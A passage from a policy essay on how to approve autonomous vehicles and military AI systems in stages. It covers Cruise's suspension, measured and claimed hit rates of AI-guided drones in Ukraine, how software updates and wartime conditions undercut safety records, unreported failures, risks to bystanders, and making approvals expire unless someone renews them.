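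The suspension shows that California could withdraw an approval quickly. The state had more trouble learning what had happened, because Cruise, which was seeking permission to expand, also held the video. A regulator that received the cars' recordings automatically would not have had to rely on Cruise's description. The staged approvals also hadn't distinguished between the two companies, since both had satisfied the same commission in August.

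### Measured results and claims from Ukraine

Ukrainian forces have used AI-guided drones under conditions that favor learning from use. Small attack drones cost a few hundred dollars, crews launch them in large numbers, and most carry cameras, so failures are cheap and often recorded. In the most common kind of AI guidance, a pilot chooses a target and the software steers the drone through the end of its flight, after jamming has cut the radio link.

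In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the research institute CSIS wrote that this guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These figures are estimates, not results from a published trial. A month earlier, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense institute, reported that 60 to 80 percent of small attack drones failed to reach their targets, so as many as 40 percent might have succeeded. Depending on which figures are right, AI guidance could multiply hits by anywhere from less than two to eight.

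Even an accurate count of hits would not show how much AI guidance helps. Crews may save their AI-guided drones for clear days and vehicles in the open, where an ordinary drone would also do well. Ukraine's government rewards units for strikes they can prove on video, which produces a large archive of successes but less evidence about drones that missed or hit the wrong thing. Both sides also use drones controlled through a long optical fiber, which radio jamming can't affect, so a fair test would compare AI-guided drones with those as well.

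One unit could test the main claim in a few days by choosing at random which kind of drone to launch at each target. If the true hit rates are 15 and 75 percent, 20 launches of each kind would produce about 3 hits for one and 15 for the other, a gap that would almost never arise by chance. Measuring the rate of mistakes would take much longer, because the unit would need 299 launches without an attack on a wrong target to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in 100 launches leads to one.

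A good result would also apply to only part of the problem. A drone that pursues a target its pilot has selected is semi-autonomous, so its hit rate does little to show how reliably a turret can decide for itself whether a man by the road is a soldier.

### Updates that reset the record

A clean record, like a test result, applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Bishop and colleagues assume that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. That assumption is plausible for a crane in a factory, but not for a car whose developers constantly revise its software.

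The old record still counts if the new version is at least as safe, but developers can't assume this, even when an update is meant to fix a known fault. In the fall of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Waymo changed its software in November, but the district recorded further violations afterward. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to learned software might just make its failure rate go up and down.

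An army can also reduce the danger by releasing updates in stages. Suppose a hundred trucks make ten runs a day each, and a new version contains a fault that causes an accident once in 1,000 runs. If every truck gets the update at once, the army should expect about one accident a day. If five trucks get it first, the army should expect about one in 20 days, which gives the engineers time to find the fault before the other 95 trucks get the update. The old version has to remain safe to use in the meantime, and it may not be if the update was meant to defeat a new kind of jamming.

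### Peacetime records in wartime

Years of quiet deliveries are weak evidence of how a truck will perform under attack, when an enemy helps to choose the conditions. One remedy is to keep a separate record for each situation. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of learned components in vehicles, updates its confidence situation by situation as evidence arrives. Suppose the truck has completed 10,000 runs without failure, but its signals were jammed on only 12 of them, during an exercise. At 95 percent confidence, those 12 runs show only that the truck fails on less than about 22 percent of jammed runs.

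The commander should then treat the start of a war as a new first stage, using only a few trucks on routes where a failure would do little harm. Exercises against a determined mock enemy can shorten that stage. A missile defense battery cannot start small if the first day of the war brings the largest attack, so its approval has to rest on evidence gathered beforehand, or on an official's open decision to accept the gap in that evidence.

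### Failures that nobody reports

A record may show no failures only because nobody reported them. If soldiers reported every failure, 299 runs without a report would show that the truck fails less than about once in 100 runs. If they report only one failure in three, the same record shows only that it fails less than about three times in 100. Soldiers may not report failures because a report means paperwork or blame, and developers may not because the next stage depends on a clean record.

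Reports can also omit details that assessors need. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that, in 50,000 decisions, twice brakes needlessly and twice fails to brake in an emergency. If the log recorded only "four failures," an assessor couldn't tell how many were missed emergencies. Salako and Muhammad found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

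Automatic recording would resolve much of this if someone other than the developer holds the data. The log should include the software version, the conditions, what the sensors detected and the outcome. Some cases will still need interpretation. When a monitor brakes and no accident follows, the outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad therefore describe reconstructing what would have happened without it, though this relies on a model that may be wrong.

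### People who bear the cost of learning

Staged use turns part of the public into test subjects. The woman the Cruise car dragged was not a customer and had not agreed to take part. Later passengers benefit from what a company learns from an accident, but the injured person bears the harm.

Counter-drone weapons pose a similar risk to air travelers. According to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026), jamming can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners. The Cipher Brief's opinion column *Defending the Homeland* recounts that in February 2026, operators of a counter-drone laser at El Paso fired at party balloons without coordinating with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and officials closed the airspace. Hegseth later said the department had shown on the southern border that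 such lasers can work safely alongside civilian aviation.

In November 2026 five federal departments agreed on a common process for testing and using these systems. The FAA will assess the safety of proposed systems and can restrict airspace if it thinks more protection is needed. This gives a role to an agency that is responsible for passengers' safety and doesn't need the weapon. But restricting airspace protects passengers by keeping their flights away, so they still bear some of the burden.

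It would be fairer to test the system first around people who have agreed to the risk, such as the developer's own staff, and to expose others only after those trials. When outsiders can't be asked, someone who represents them should be able to stop the trial, and anyone it injures should be compensated without having to prove what went wrong inside the software. An army can do most of this around its bases in peacetime. In a war zone, it may be able to do little more than choose routes away from villages.

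### Temporary approvals that never end

Once units depend on a system, they will notice its loss if it is withdrawn. By then, officers have trained on it, older equipment has gone to storage, and a temporary approval is easy to renew. Topcu and colleagues stress that assurance is not given once and for all, but someone still has to reopen the approval decision.

Drug regulation shows how long it can take to test and reverse an early approval. In 2011 the FDA gave early approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker confirm the benefit in a further trial. The trial finished in 2019 and found no benefit. The agency proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the company contested this, and Makena stayed on sale until 2023. In late 2022 Congress let the agency require that a confirming trial be under way before it grants such an approval.

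Fielding authorities could adopt the same rule and make approvals expire unless somebody renews them. An approval for the supply truck might end after 40 truck-months or at the first injury, whichever comes first. An official who does not run the program would then have to sign a new one, based on the evidence collected since the last, for the truck to stay in use. The army would also have to keep enough ordinary trucks and drivers to carry the loads if nobody signs.
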